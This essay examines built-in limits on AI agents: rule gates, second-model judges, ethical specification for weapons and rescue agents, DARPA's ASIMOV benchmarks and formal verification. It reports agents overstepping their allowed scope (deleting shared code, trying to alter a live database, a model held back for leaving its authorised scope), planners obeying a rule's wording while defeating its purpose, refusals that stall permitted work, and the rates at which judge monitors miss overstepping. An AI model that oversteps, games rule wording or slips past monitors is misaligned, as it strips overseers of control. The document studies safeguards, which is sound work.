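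One failure is enough to show that training and instructions didn't hold, while eighty clean runs don't rule out a failure in the eighty-first. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company had reason to take these results seriously because some of its agents had reached real systems during tests that summer. The decision shows that a leading developer didn't trust the model's own restraint enough to release it, though the decision alone doesn't show how often the model exceeded its scope.

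### Software between the model and its tools

AgentSpec, which Wang and colleagues were testing with those 750 instructions, applies rules to an agent's actions before they happen. Users write the rules in a small language made for the purpose. One for the flood agent might look like this:

```
rule @rated_load
trigger send_boat
check passengers_exceed_rating
enforce stop
end
```

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a check, which is a condition written as a short function, and an enforcement, which is what happens if the condition is true. AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a prescribed action, or have the model reconsider. If the designers choose reconsideration, the decision goes back to the model, and the rule is no longer an architecture-level limit.

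The checks took under 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds. AgentSpec flagged 333 of the code-writing agent's 422 attempts to run something, or 79%. It flagged nothing in two categories, because the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Without those categories the rate is 91%, which matches the "over 90%" that Wang and colleagues report. In these tests AgentSpec only flagged programs. The researchers themselves then decided whether each one could run, and they allowed about one in six because it was harmless.

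AgentSpec stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any hazardous tasks across ten categories of hazard. Without it, the robot had carried out 79% of the tasks in the category for breaking and dropping things and 29% of those that risked a fire. Success at safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with AgentSpec in place. AgentSpec also kept a self-driving car within the law in all eight scenarios tested. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for code from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, and took the driving rules from earlier work on the same scenarios. The results therefore show that rules can stop hazards their writers already know about.

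Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, adds rules about the order of actions. A shop's agent must identify a customer, and confirm that the order belongs to that customer, before it opens the order. Agent-C keeps a record of every call and its result. Let *T* be that record with the proposed call added, and *Ψ* the rules. The call goes through only if

*T* ∧ *Ψ*

can be true, which means that at least one continuation of the record would satisfy the rules. If none would, Agent-C makes the model write a different call. After a set number of failures it issues an error message that changes nothing. Kamath and colleagues prove that a call which breaks the rules never goes through, whatever the model writes.

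Agent-C's guarantee is weaker than a shield's. A shield requires a safe way forward however the environment responds, while Agent-C requires only that one be logically possible. The difference hardly matters for refunds, but it does for the boat that was three streets out with four units of fuel, because a safe return may be consistent with the record even if it is physically impossible.

Kamath and colleagues compared four arrangements using Qwen3-32B, a freely available model. One arrangement used DynaGuard, a second language model that judges whether the agent is following the policy.

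| Protection | Kept to the policy | Kept to it and finished the task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instructions | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

The percentages are for ordinary shop tasks, and the times are averages across the shop and the airline. Agent-C's perfect score in the first column is almost guaranteed by its design, as it was for Besanson's gate. More surprisingly, Agent-C also got more done (second column) despite being stricter, apparently because it pushes the model towards a permitted call instead of just refusing. Its advantage over AgentSpec disappeared in the airline tasks, where Agent-C scored 35.8% and AgentSpec 38.7%. Agent-C's developers ran this comparison themselves and wrote the AgentSpec rules used in it.

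### Blocked, but not finished

Another study on τ-bench, by Dantas and colleagues, had a much worse result. Its gate blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the gate blocked one unsafe action, the agents tended to try another, and many never got back to a permitted way of doing the task. Dantas and colleagues call this gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks the "verifier tax".

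The two studies are hard to reconcile. The study with poor results used two fairly small models, but Agent-C achieved 42% in the shop with an even smaller one. This suggests that the gate's design, particularly whether the agent gets a permitted alternative, is a more likely explanation than model size. It isn't proof, because the models and setups differed in other ways. Dantas and colleagues give both findings their lowest grade of certainty.

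They also suggest that a bare refusal might do harm because models rarely see refusals in training. After a refusal, a model is in an unfamiliar situation and more likely to err, and each error makes the situation less familiar. If the error rate per step is *ε*, the expected number of errors over *T* steps is around *Tε* when errors don't compound, but it can grow in proportion to *T*²*ε* when they do. No study in the review tests this explanation.

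The more recent *Soteria* (2026) blocks a call that breaks the rules and gives the agent a recovery plan that software has already verified. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends rules to groups of agents, so that one agent's permission to act can depend on what another has done. The flood agent would need rules of this kind for its drones and boats.

Another approach is to predict violations before the planner makes a forbidden call. ProbGuard, one of the systems in the review, learns from past runs how likely each situation is to end in a violation. In driving simulations it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, without false alarms. With household robots it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the robots still finished 80% of their tasks. That much warning could help the watch officer in the strait. In the flood nobody is there to receive it, so it would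 have to trigger a fallback action.

Developers of civil emergency systems mostly use simpler methods. Dantas and colleagues describe ResQConnect, a disaster-response platform, and a wildfire-monitoring system. Both systems run their agents in a fixed order and restrict the form of their outputs. Their developers report strong reliability in tests but have not formally proved any safety properties.

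### A permitted message with a forbidden purpose

External enforcement provides a valuable but narrow guarantee that no action breaking a written rule will happen, as long as every action has to pass through the gate and the facts in the record are right.

Rules can check the form of a call, but the harm may lie in its meaning. Suppose the strait agent may send the nearest base a summary of the night's sightings. A rule can check that the message goes to the right base, contains no secret codes and is under a page long, but not whether it makes four fishing boats sound like the start of an attack. If it does, the officer who reads it, rather than the agent, raises the alert level, and the agent has broken no rule.

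Likewise, the flood agent might tell a family on a roof to stay where they are because a boat is coming. This advice could save them or drown them, depending on whether a boat is actually on its way. An engineer could add a rule that checks such promises against the boats' schedule, but only after anticipating that kind of promise, and the agent can phrase it in many ways.

Clear rules run into the same problem when facts are missing. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the value of checking an agent's record depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. If nobody logs how many people boarded a boat, checking the record against a rule about rated loads won't detect overloading, however well the rule is written.

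A language model can help write more rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have one model turn an agent's instructions into formal rules and another criticise them, and an ordinary program then enforces the result. On a set of medical tasks, these rules covered much more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. The program can therefore block more of what the instructions forbid, but a rule against misleading people would still need something that can recognise a misleading message.

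### A second model as the judge

A second language model could do that, since it can read the message, the task and the circumstances together. Anthropic uses one in the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming agent, to approve or block the agent's tool calls. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents overstepped, which it attributes to the model being overeager. In some, an agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, or tried to alter a live database. A general rule against deleting things would have been little use, because programmers often want things deleted.

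A summary by gu-log (2026) gives the results of Anthropic's tests. The judge works in two stages.

| | Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Missed, of 52 real cases of overstepping |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Full judge | 0.4% | 17% |

The full judge interrupts people about twenty times less often, but it misses more than twice as much. Its 17% miss rate is uncertain, because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the judge missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in an outside test of 128 scenarios where the agent's permissions were ambiguous. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the outside testers picked hard cases on purpose. They do show that a judge's miss rate depends on the cases, so there is no single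 figure a buyer could look up.

Anthropic has since made the judge the default for several groups of customers, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The realistic alternative was often a person clicking "approve". Machine Heart cites Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of requests. Most of those requests were probably fine, but such a high rate suggests that people did not read each one closely.

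A judge is only partly an architecture-level limit. The architecture prevents a call from running until the judge has passed it, but the verdict depends on another model's training. Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of *COMPASS*, their framework for ethical agents, makes it technically impossible for an application to bypass the ethical checks. But the checks are scores from a small language model, Mistral-7B, which they run with some randomness, so the same request can score differently on different occasions and may pass by chance. They acknowledge that people haven't yet validated the model's judgements.

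The planner and the judge may also make the same mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the planner proposes a forbidden action, and *q* the chance that the judge passes an action of the kind this planner wrongly proposes. The chance that a forbidden action gets through is

*pq*

Suppose a planner has a 0.1 chance of producing an unsafe plan, and a second model, acting as judge, has a chance *q* of missing it. If *q* is also 0.1, an unsafe plan gets through 1 time in 100. But if both models learned from similar text and misread the same situations, *q* could be close to 1, and the judge would add almost no protection. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model which produces an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticise itself.

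For their benchmark, Li and colleagues had 11 models score their own violations afterwards, in a separate role as judge. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview recognised 96% of its violations as unethical, GPT-5.5 recognised 82%, and gpt-oss-20b, the lowest, recognised 61%. This suggests that even a copy of the planner could make a useful judge. But these models had a scoring guide and the complete record of a finished run, whereas a judge at the gate has to decide on one call before anyone knows how the run will end.

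A judge tuned for programmers might also be wrong for an agent working in a flood. Suppose the flood agent makes 2,000 tool calls in a night, 10 of which overstep its limits, and Anthropic's error rates still apply. The full judge would wrongly block about 8 legitimate calls and let through one or two bad ones. The first stage alone would probably let through no more than one bad call, but it would block about 170 legitimate ones. A programmer can retry a wrongly blocked call or approve it by hand. The flood agent is out of contact with anyone who could approve the call, so each wrong block could stop a boat from leaving.

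## Can ethical limits be written down precisely enough?

A gate, a checker or a second model acting as judge can enforce a limit only if somebody has put it into words. A limit such as "no more than eight people aboard" is easy to write and test. According to the specification objection, the most important limits are rarely so simple. Their key terms need judgement, the limits conflict with each other, and a planner that searches hard enough will find plans that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose.

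The law of war is a good place to test this, because lawyers have spent more than a century trying to write it down.

### Who counts as a civilian

The rule of *distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Software can apply part of this rule. It can check whether a building is on a no-strike list, and it can often recognise a tank or a red cross painted on a roof.

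People are harder to classify. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian is roughly anyone who doesn't belong to the armed forces, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A man talking into a phone on a rooftop may be directing mortar fire or describing it to a relative. A camera records the same image either way, because the difference is in his intent.

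Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that nobody has a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. In his view, better sensors wouldn't solve this because a machine would still lack the common sense and situational awareness that soldiers use to tell civilians from combatants.

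One reply is that the machine needs only a probability, which software can estimate from thousands of past cases. But somebody must then decide how high the probability has to be. Let *p* be the chance that the man is a lawful target, and suppose that killing a civilian by mistake is *k* times as bad as letting a combatant go. Firing has an expected cost of *k*(1 − *p*) and holding fire has an expected cost of *p*, so firing is the lesser evil only if

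*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If *k* is 9, *p* must be at least 90% before the weapon fires, and if *k* is 99, it must be at least 99%. Better data can improve the estimate of *p* but can't determine *k*. Setting the threshold at 85% implies that killing a civilian is slightly less than six times as bad as letting a soldier escape, whether or not the designers considered that comparison.

### How much harm is too much

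*Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A computer can do more of this assessment than critics sometimes allow, but it can't do the parts that determine whether the harm would be excessive.

| Question | What software can work out | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
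| How many civilians would the attack harm? | The blast radius, and how many people are usually there at that hour | Whether to count later deaths, such as those from a power cut at a hospital |
| What would the attack achieve? | The chance of destroying the target | What destroying it is worth to the wider campaign |
| Is the harm excessive? | Which of two numbers is larger | How much harm a given advantage can justify |

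If *H* is the expected harm and *A* the expected advantage, a programmer could write the rule as

*H* ≤ *cA*

where *c* is the number of civilian casualties that one unit of advantage can justify. Nobody can measure *c*. In Arkin's governor, that judgement is hidden in the grade for each target's importance. Sharkey calls choosing the weapon that does the least damage the easy proportionality problem, and deciding whether to use force at all the hard one.

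Human commanders don't have a value for *c* either, and two of them may disagree about the same strike. An unsuccessful applicant for Pentagon ethics funding told The New Republic that an AI could, in theory, follow the law of armed conflict far more strictly than people do. That seems right for the law's strict rules. Fear or anger won't make a machine forget a no-strike list. But an AI can't apply "excessive" strictly until somebody chooses a number, and a wrong number used by every drone in a fleet does far more damage than one commander's bad judgement.

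Civil rules also contain words that are hard to define precisely. The flood agent's boats must not abandon a person they have "reached". A boat might be five metres from a woman at a window, with a fence in between, when the planner is about to send it elsewhere. An engineer could define "reached" as within three metres, which a machine can apply, but the rule would then not protect the woman.

### When two rules conflict

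Suppose a boat rated for eight is carrying eight people, one of them bleeding badly, when a ninth swims up and grabs the side. Taking him aboard breaks the rule on rated loads, and leaving him breaks the rule on abandonment. Under the earlier version of the rule, the answer is to wait and call another boat, but the injured passenger may die during the wait.

Designers can settle conflicts in advance by ranking the rules, as Hayashi and colleagues did with their six ethical criteria, or by giving each consideration a weight. Either way, somebody makes a moral choice that can be hard to see in the finished system. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes calculating the weights automatically, so that a simulation can compare thousands of situations without asking a person. The method assumes that a way to measure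 ethical attributes already exists.

In an example from Akay and colleagues, a military wants to know which of two scenarios is better suited to using an autonomous weapon. Scenario 1 scores 15 for force protection (roughly, the military advantage) and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2 scores 8 and 10. The researchers weight the two attributes using three formulas, based on how much each attribute's scores vary across simulated situations.

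| Basis of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in each attribute | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Disagreement between simulation and expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Each attribute compared with the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

Scenario 1 ranks first whenever force protection gets more than about 46% of the weight, so the ranking depends on which formula sets the weights. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement matters, because only the formula that includes an expert's opinion reverses the ranking. But the expert never said that proportionality was 13 times as important as force protection. The formula gives the most weight to whichever attribute has the largest gap between the expert's opinion and the simulation's results, and here that happened to be proportionality.

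Akay and colleagues also argue that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should count for less, because they do little to distinguish the options. In a weapon, this reasoning could give deaths the least weight in the wars where they vary least between scenarios, though it makes sense for a shopper comparing prices that hardly differ. In the main proposal a commander still makes the final choice, but the researchers add that an autonomous system could use the method to decide on its own whether to fire.

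Designers can also look for conflicts before the system encounters them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a language model generates a situation that tests a rule, along with a yes-or-no question. The question then leads to an amendment that makes the rule more general. This should find exceptions much faster than a committee would, though each amendment still involves choosing one side of a dilemma.

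### Obeying the wording

A rule removes only the plans that its wording covers, and the planner then picks the highest-scoring plan that is left.

The flood agent could obey the rule on rated loads by putting eight people in the boat and towing six more behind it on a door. It could avoid "abandoning" anyone by keeping boats just outside the three-metre line until it has worked out where the largest group is. The strait agent may never use all three of its drone, its radar and a raised alert against the same ship, but it could use two of them against the patrol boat and the third against the boat's escort, 50 metres away, which would alarm the patrol boat's captain just as much.

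A long search is likely to produce plans that exploit gaps in a rule's wording, just as repeated attempts make it likely that a plan will get past a governor. If one plan in 1,000 exploits such a gap, a planner that generates 10,000 will produce about ten. These will tend to score well, because the rule forbids something that would help the planner meet its objective. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons may likewise technically follow orders while behaving in ways that people would find unacceptable.

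Engineers can close each gap as they find it. They can also write the rule about results instead of actions. For example, the rule could limit how many people depend on one engine, whether they are in the boat or behind it. That version is harder to get around, but the boat needs a way to detect the people on the door behind it.

### Narrow rules and the benefit of the doubt

Defenders of architecture-level limits have a good reply to much of this: designers can encode a few narrow rules of engagement rather than the whole law of war, let alone ethics. Such rules might list buildings never to attack, set a zone to stay out of, or specify a type of target that the weapon may engage. Commanders and lawyers make the difficult judgements beforehand, and the machine enforces the result. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote in *Teaching AI What It Should and Shouldn’t Do* (2024) that putting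 human intent, laws, policies and norms into logical languages needs further work. Narrow rules avoid most of that work, but they leave most situations uncovered, so the system needs some way to handle the rest.

The usual answer is to refuse when in doubt. For weapons, the 1977 protocol already requires this: attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The rule also works without an exact value for *k*. If designers agree only that killing a civilian is far worse than missing a soldier, they can make the weapon hold fire unless the target is almost certainly a soldier.

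People decide the remaining cases. In the strait, the agent could hand any unclear sighting to the watch officer, who can look at the video, telephone a colleague and decide. This reply is weaker when the officer has little time or information, but it is strong in quiet conditions. Narrow rules, refusal and human judgment in the hard cases together answer the specification objection fairly well if the agent has time to wait.

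### When refusing also kills

The flood agent often can't. Suppose a boat rated for eight people has taken a group off a roof in the dark. They are moving about, so the load reading fluctuates, and the checker estimates a 40% chance that nine or more are aboard. Under "refuse when in doubt", the boat stays tied to the building until the reading is clear.

Let *q* be the chance that leaving would break the rule, *L* the expected deaths if the boat leaves overloaded, and *W* the expected deaths from waiting. Ignoring the other risks of the trip, refusing is the safer choice only if

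*qL* > *W*

If *L* is 0.3 and *W* is 0.2, because the building is failing, leaving costs 0.12 expected deaths and waiting costs 0.2. The boat should go, and it should still go if the chance of an overload were 60%. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones for the clinic.)

For most weapons, *W* is small, so even slight doubt justifies holding fire. In a rescue, it can be large. The difference is what happens if the machine does nothing, which doesn't depend only on whether it carries a weapon. *W* is also large for a ship's air-defence gun facing an incoming missile. If the gun follows the rule of refusing when in doubt and holds fire because the target might be an airliner, the missile could sink the ship.

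The emergency service could fix this by setting a second limit in advance. A boat could carry eight people normally, eleven if the building is about to collapse, and never twelve. Nobody has to make a new moral decision during the flood, and no plan can exceed eleven. This is better than having the agent calculate *qL* and *W* each time and pick the smaller, because the planner would then be trading the rated load against rescues again.

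The problem then becomes deciding what counts as "about to collapse". A planner that can rescue three more people by declaring an emergency will tend to declare one too readily, so the declaration has to come from a component that is not rewarded for making it, perhaps one that measures the building's tilt. Even then, the service has to accept that some boats will leave with eleven people and capsize. Choosing that risk in advance is uncomfortable, but refusing in every doubtful case also means accepting that some people will die in buildings that collapse.

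### DARPA's attempt to measure it

The National Security Commission on AI said in 2021 that autonomous weapons can be lawful if a human authorises their use and they are "properly designed and tested". Ross Coffey, an American army officer, noted in *Ethics* (2021), a paper for the Naval War College, that the commission's 747-page report hardly explains that phrase. Coffey thought that its meaning had to come from ethics, and that ethics gives only qualitative answers.

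DARPA has since sought quantitative benchmarks through a call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The program, which doesn't build weapons, funds benchmarks that would measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it, on a scale modelled on engineering's readiness levels for new technology. The call suggests measuring observable signs such as no-strike lists, estimates of collateral damage and the proportional use of force. Software can consult a no-strike list directly, but it can't score proportional force without a value for *c*.

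The programme has two phases of 12 months each. By the end of the second, a benchmark should be able to assess 95% of test scenarios and return the correct readiness level in 95% of trials. In DARPA's worked example of the second target, 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios get the same score, so repeatability is 60%. A benchmark that gave every weapon the same score would therefore have 100% repeatability. Requiring the correct level rules out such a benchmark, but only if someone already knows the correct level.

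In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX (the parent company of Raytheon), Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work. MIT joined Saab's team, and ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* reports that Arizona State University joined the University of New South Wales team. According to The New Republic, DARPA's budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025. T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

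The call warned that researchers would probably need DARPA's permission to publish, but the December announcement promised that the work would be public. Some of it is now public, and the most developed public result appears to be a benchmark that Diller, Barnes and colleagues built with DARPA money and presented in *REBAR* (2026). Arslan Basharat, who co-wrote the paper, leads the ASIMOV project at Kitware.

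### Fog, rain and bystanders

REBAR starts from the Pentagon's five principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Diller and colleagues break these down into 43 attributes, then 121 kinds of behaviour, then 135 observables, or things a simulator can record. For each observable, a table converts test conditions into a difficulty score of up to 100. When a drone has to recognise vehicles, for example, the score depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude.

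DARPA had asked for a measure of how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they detect objects. REBAR includes observables that come closer to this, but its most fully explained example of "ethical difficulty" is largely about weather conditions, which make it harder to see but not necessarily harder to decide what is right.

A test's difficulty is the lowest difficulty score among its conditions, so that a drone isn't credited with passing a hard test when part of it was easy. A flight through the thickest fog at midday therefore counts as very easy, because midday is scored as very easy. This means a drone's failures on tests rated easy may be more forgivable than they look.

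Diller and colleagues tried REBAR on a simulated drone, running simple demonstration software, that had to find and report targets such as a mobile radar. They tested 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well hidden the target was, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in the configurations rated easiest. Diller and colleagues conclude that the drone shouldn't go anywhere civilians are likely to be. This finding is useful because it would not have been clear from the drone's mission record. It also fits the specification objection, because the drone could recognise civilians and still not act as their presence required.

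REBAR combines results in an odder way. Each run gets a score, which is the lowest difficulty among the observables the drone passed, and a confidence figure, which is the share it passed. Suppose three observables have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails only the easiest, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67%. Anyone who reads both figures can see what happened, but a buyer who looks only at the score would prefer the worse drone, and a developer could raise a drone's score by making it fail easy tests.

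*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and Saab, starts from the view that people's ethical judgements differ and that no formula can capture them. Its method models objective measurements separately from the value judgements of the people affected, then uses both to choose which scenarios to test next. This makes it clearer where the values come from, but the results depend on whom the testers ask.

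Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is sceptical of the whole effort. He told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative", and that people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some bad decisions and learning from them. This is a better argument against calling a machine ethical than against testing one, because testers can count how often a drone marks a target beside a bystander without a theory of character. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the programme on narrower grounds, saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

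Even a good score would leave the main decisions open. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a separate benchmark that gives language models multiple-choice questions on military law and doctrine, cautions that a strong result shows competence at structured judgements, not readiness for autonomous use. A commander would still have to decide what pass mark to require near a school. Because REBAR's users can adjust its difficulty tables, two militaries could also give the same drone different scores in the same simulated street.

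## Can anyone prove that the limits hold?

Suppose an emergency service has agreed on a precise rule that its boats must never leave with more than eight people aboard. Before it trusts the flood agent, it will want somebody to show that the rule holds, which could mean three things. The first is that the checker refuses every departure when its passenger count is above eight. The second is that the agent as a whole obeys the rule, which also requires that no order can reach a boat without passing the checker. The third is that no boat ever leaves with more than eight people aboard, whatever the sensors report.

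Researchers have proved that some ethical checkers follow their rules, and they have proved a few properties of whole agents in tiny simulated worlds. Nobody seems to have proved anything like the claim about actual boats for a planning agent that works in an open environment.

### Checking every run of a program

A *model checker* works through every possible run of a program, where a test tries only one, and reports any run that breaks a stated property. Dennis and colleagues used one called AJPF to check Winfield's consequence engine, which they first had to rewrite in Java. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF examines the code the agent will run and finishes before the agent starts work, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

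To check the engine by itself, Dennis and colleagues gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. AJPF explored every one. Let *H*(*a*) mean that the engine predicts the human will fall in if the robot takes action *a*. AJPF proved that

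selected(*a*) ∧ *H*(*a*) → *H*(*b*) for every other action *b*

The engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It sends the robot into the hole only if every alternative would also do that or would harm the human. The problem is tiny by the standards of modern software, but the proof covers every case.

Dennis and colleagues then checked the robot and the engine together in a small world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It also proved that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

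The first tool could not prove that nobody would fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes blocked the robot's way. A second tool, which calculates probabilities, found that one human never fell but the other fell 71.9% of the time, because the robot always moved first to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. The grid was so crude that we can infer little about real robots from this figure. But the engine followed its rules in all of these runs, including those in which somebody fell, so proving that it follows its rules does not prove that it keeps people safe.

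### What the agent believes

Most of these properties are about what the program believes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives another example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. A boat with a faulty GPS receiver could satisfy that property while moored in the wrong place. Fisher wrote in workshop slides that verifying an agent of this kind covers "not what system does, but what it tries to do".

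The restriction is reasonable because a model checker can examine a belief-desire-intention agent's beliefs, which are stored as data, but can't examine the river itself. Engineers could add a model of the river to the check, as Dennis and colleagues did with their grid, but the proof would then apply only to the modelled river.

The team's proof that the unmanned aircraft's agent picks the least bad plan, as far as it knows, has the same restriction. The proof also rests on the designers' assumption, described in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, that the agent's conduct in ordinary flight is ethical by default because it has been tested or verified separately.

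Even a proof about an agent's beliefs can catch serious mistakes. A model checker would have found the error in the published code that ranked the aircraft's violations in reverse if the engineers had used it to check that the aircraft never chooses to hit a crewed plane rather than runway lights. It would have found nothing if they had checked only that the agent follows the ranks in its code. Someone therefore has to state the property independently of the program.

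No proof of this kind can show that the ranking is right. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) checks ethical decision models with a mathematical notation called Petri nets. It also describes a proposed way to test the ranking, an "ethical Turing test" that compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This test would help to the extent that ethicists agree.

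### World model, specification, verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose an ambitious plan for extending proofs to the outside world. They want safety-critical AI systems to carry a quantitative guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear plants do, and argue that testing alone can't provide one. Their design has three parts, each of which can be weak or strong.

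| Part | What it does | For the flood agent | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the agent's actions | Currents, boats, buildings and people | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A causal model that experts have audited, or one verified against the laws of physics |
| Specification | States which effects are acceptable | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an overloaded trip | Ordinary language that another AI interprets | Comprehensive formal rules written by hand |
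| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | A proof for each route | Improvised tests | A proof, or a firm upper limit on the chance of failure |

This limit is built into the architecture because nothing the AI produces reaches the world until the verifier has approved it, which requires a proof. The proof checker can be very small, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough.

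The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

Suppose the flood agent takes 2,000 actions in a night. The guarantee is 82% if *ε* is 1 in 10,000, and 14% if *ε* is 1 in 1,000. These are minimums, since a wrong prediction about the river doesn't always overload a boat. Shorter missions have much stronger guarantees. Over 100 actions, an *ε* of 1 in 10,000 gives 99%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

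### Can anyone model a flooded town?

One objection is that a flooded town, especially its people, is too complicated to model well enough for a proof to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a vague model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works only for uncertainty that engineers know about. An engineer who is unsure how fast the current runs can enter a range of speeds, but the model will leave out the embankment if nobody thought of it.

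They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to model. That doesn't follow, because an AI could succeed with one plan, correcting it along the way, in a world too complicated for anyone to prove that all its plans are safe.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lists them. A test report does not list them, but if the proof assumes that the embankment is sound, the emergency service can send somebody to inspect it.

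They suggest that the model list everything each person might do, rather than predict what each will do, and that the verifier require safety in every case. On a crowded roof, that list includes four people jumping into the boat at once, and if the proof has to cover the jump, the boat may not be allowed to land at all. If the engineers leave the jump out, the boat can land, but the proof no longer covers what frightened people are known to do. The strait agent has the same problem with the captain of the patrol boat, who might react to a drone in almost any way.

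Learning the model from data doesn't avoid these difficulties. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviewed 163 works and concluded that a model's predictive accuracy isn't enough to show that it is safe to use, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, control and later updates. A model of the river could be right 99% of the time, with most of its errors at the weir. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version that software can analyse formally. The paper cites early work that measures the error added by the simplification, but it presents a research programme, not a finished method.

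### From power grids to firewalls

Dalrymple launched a programme at ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, to put these ideas into practice. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its original aim was to demonstrate AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

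The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had cancelled the next stage of its machine-learning work because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon provide most of what it needed. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the programme's first application. One candidate was a formally verified firewall for connections between infrastructure such as power stations and water systems. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

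Some work on physical systems continues, including by one team that has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But neither she nor ARIA reports an agent that acts in the physical world with the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues described.

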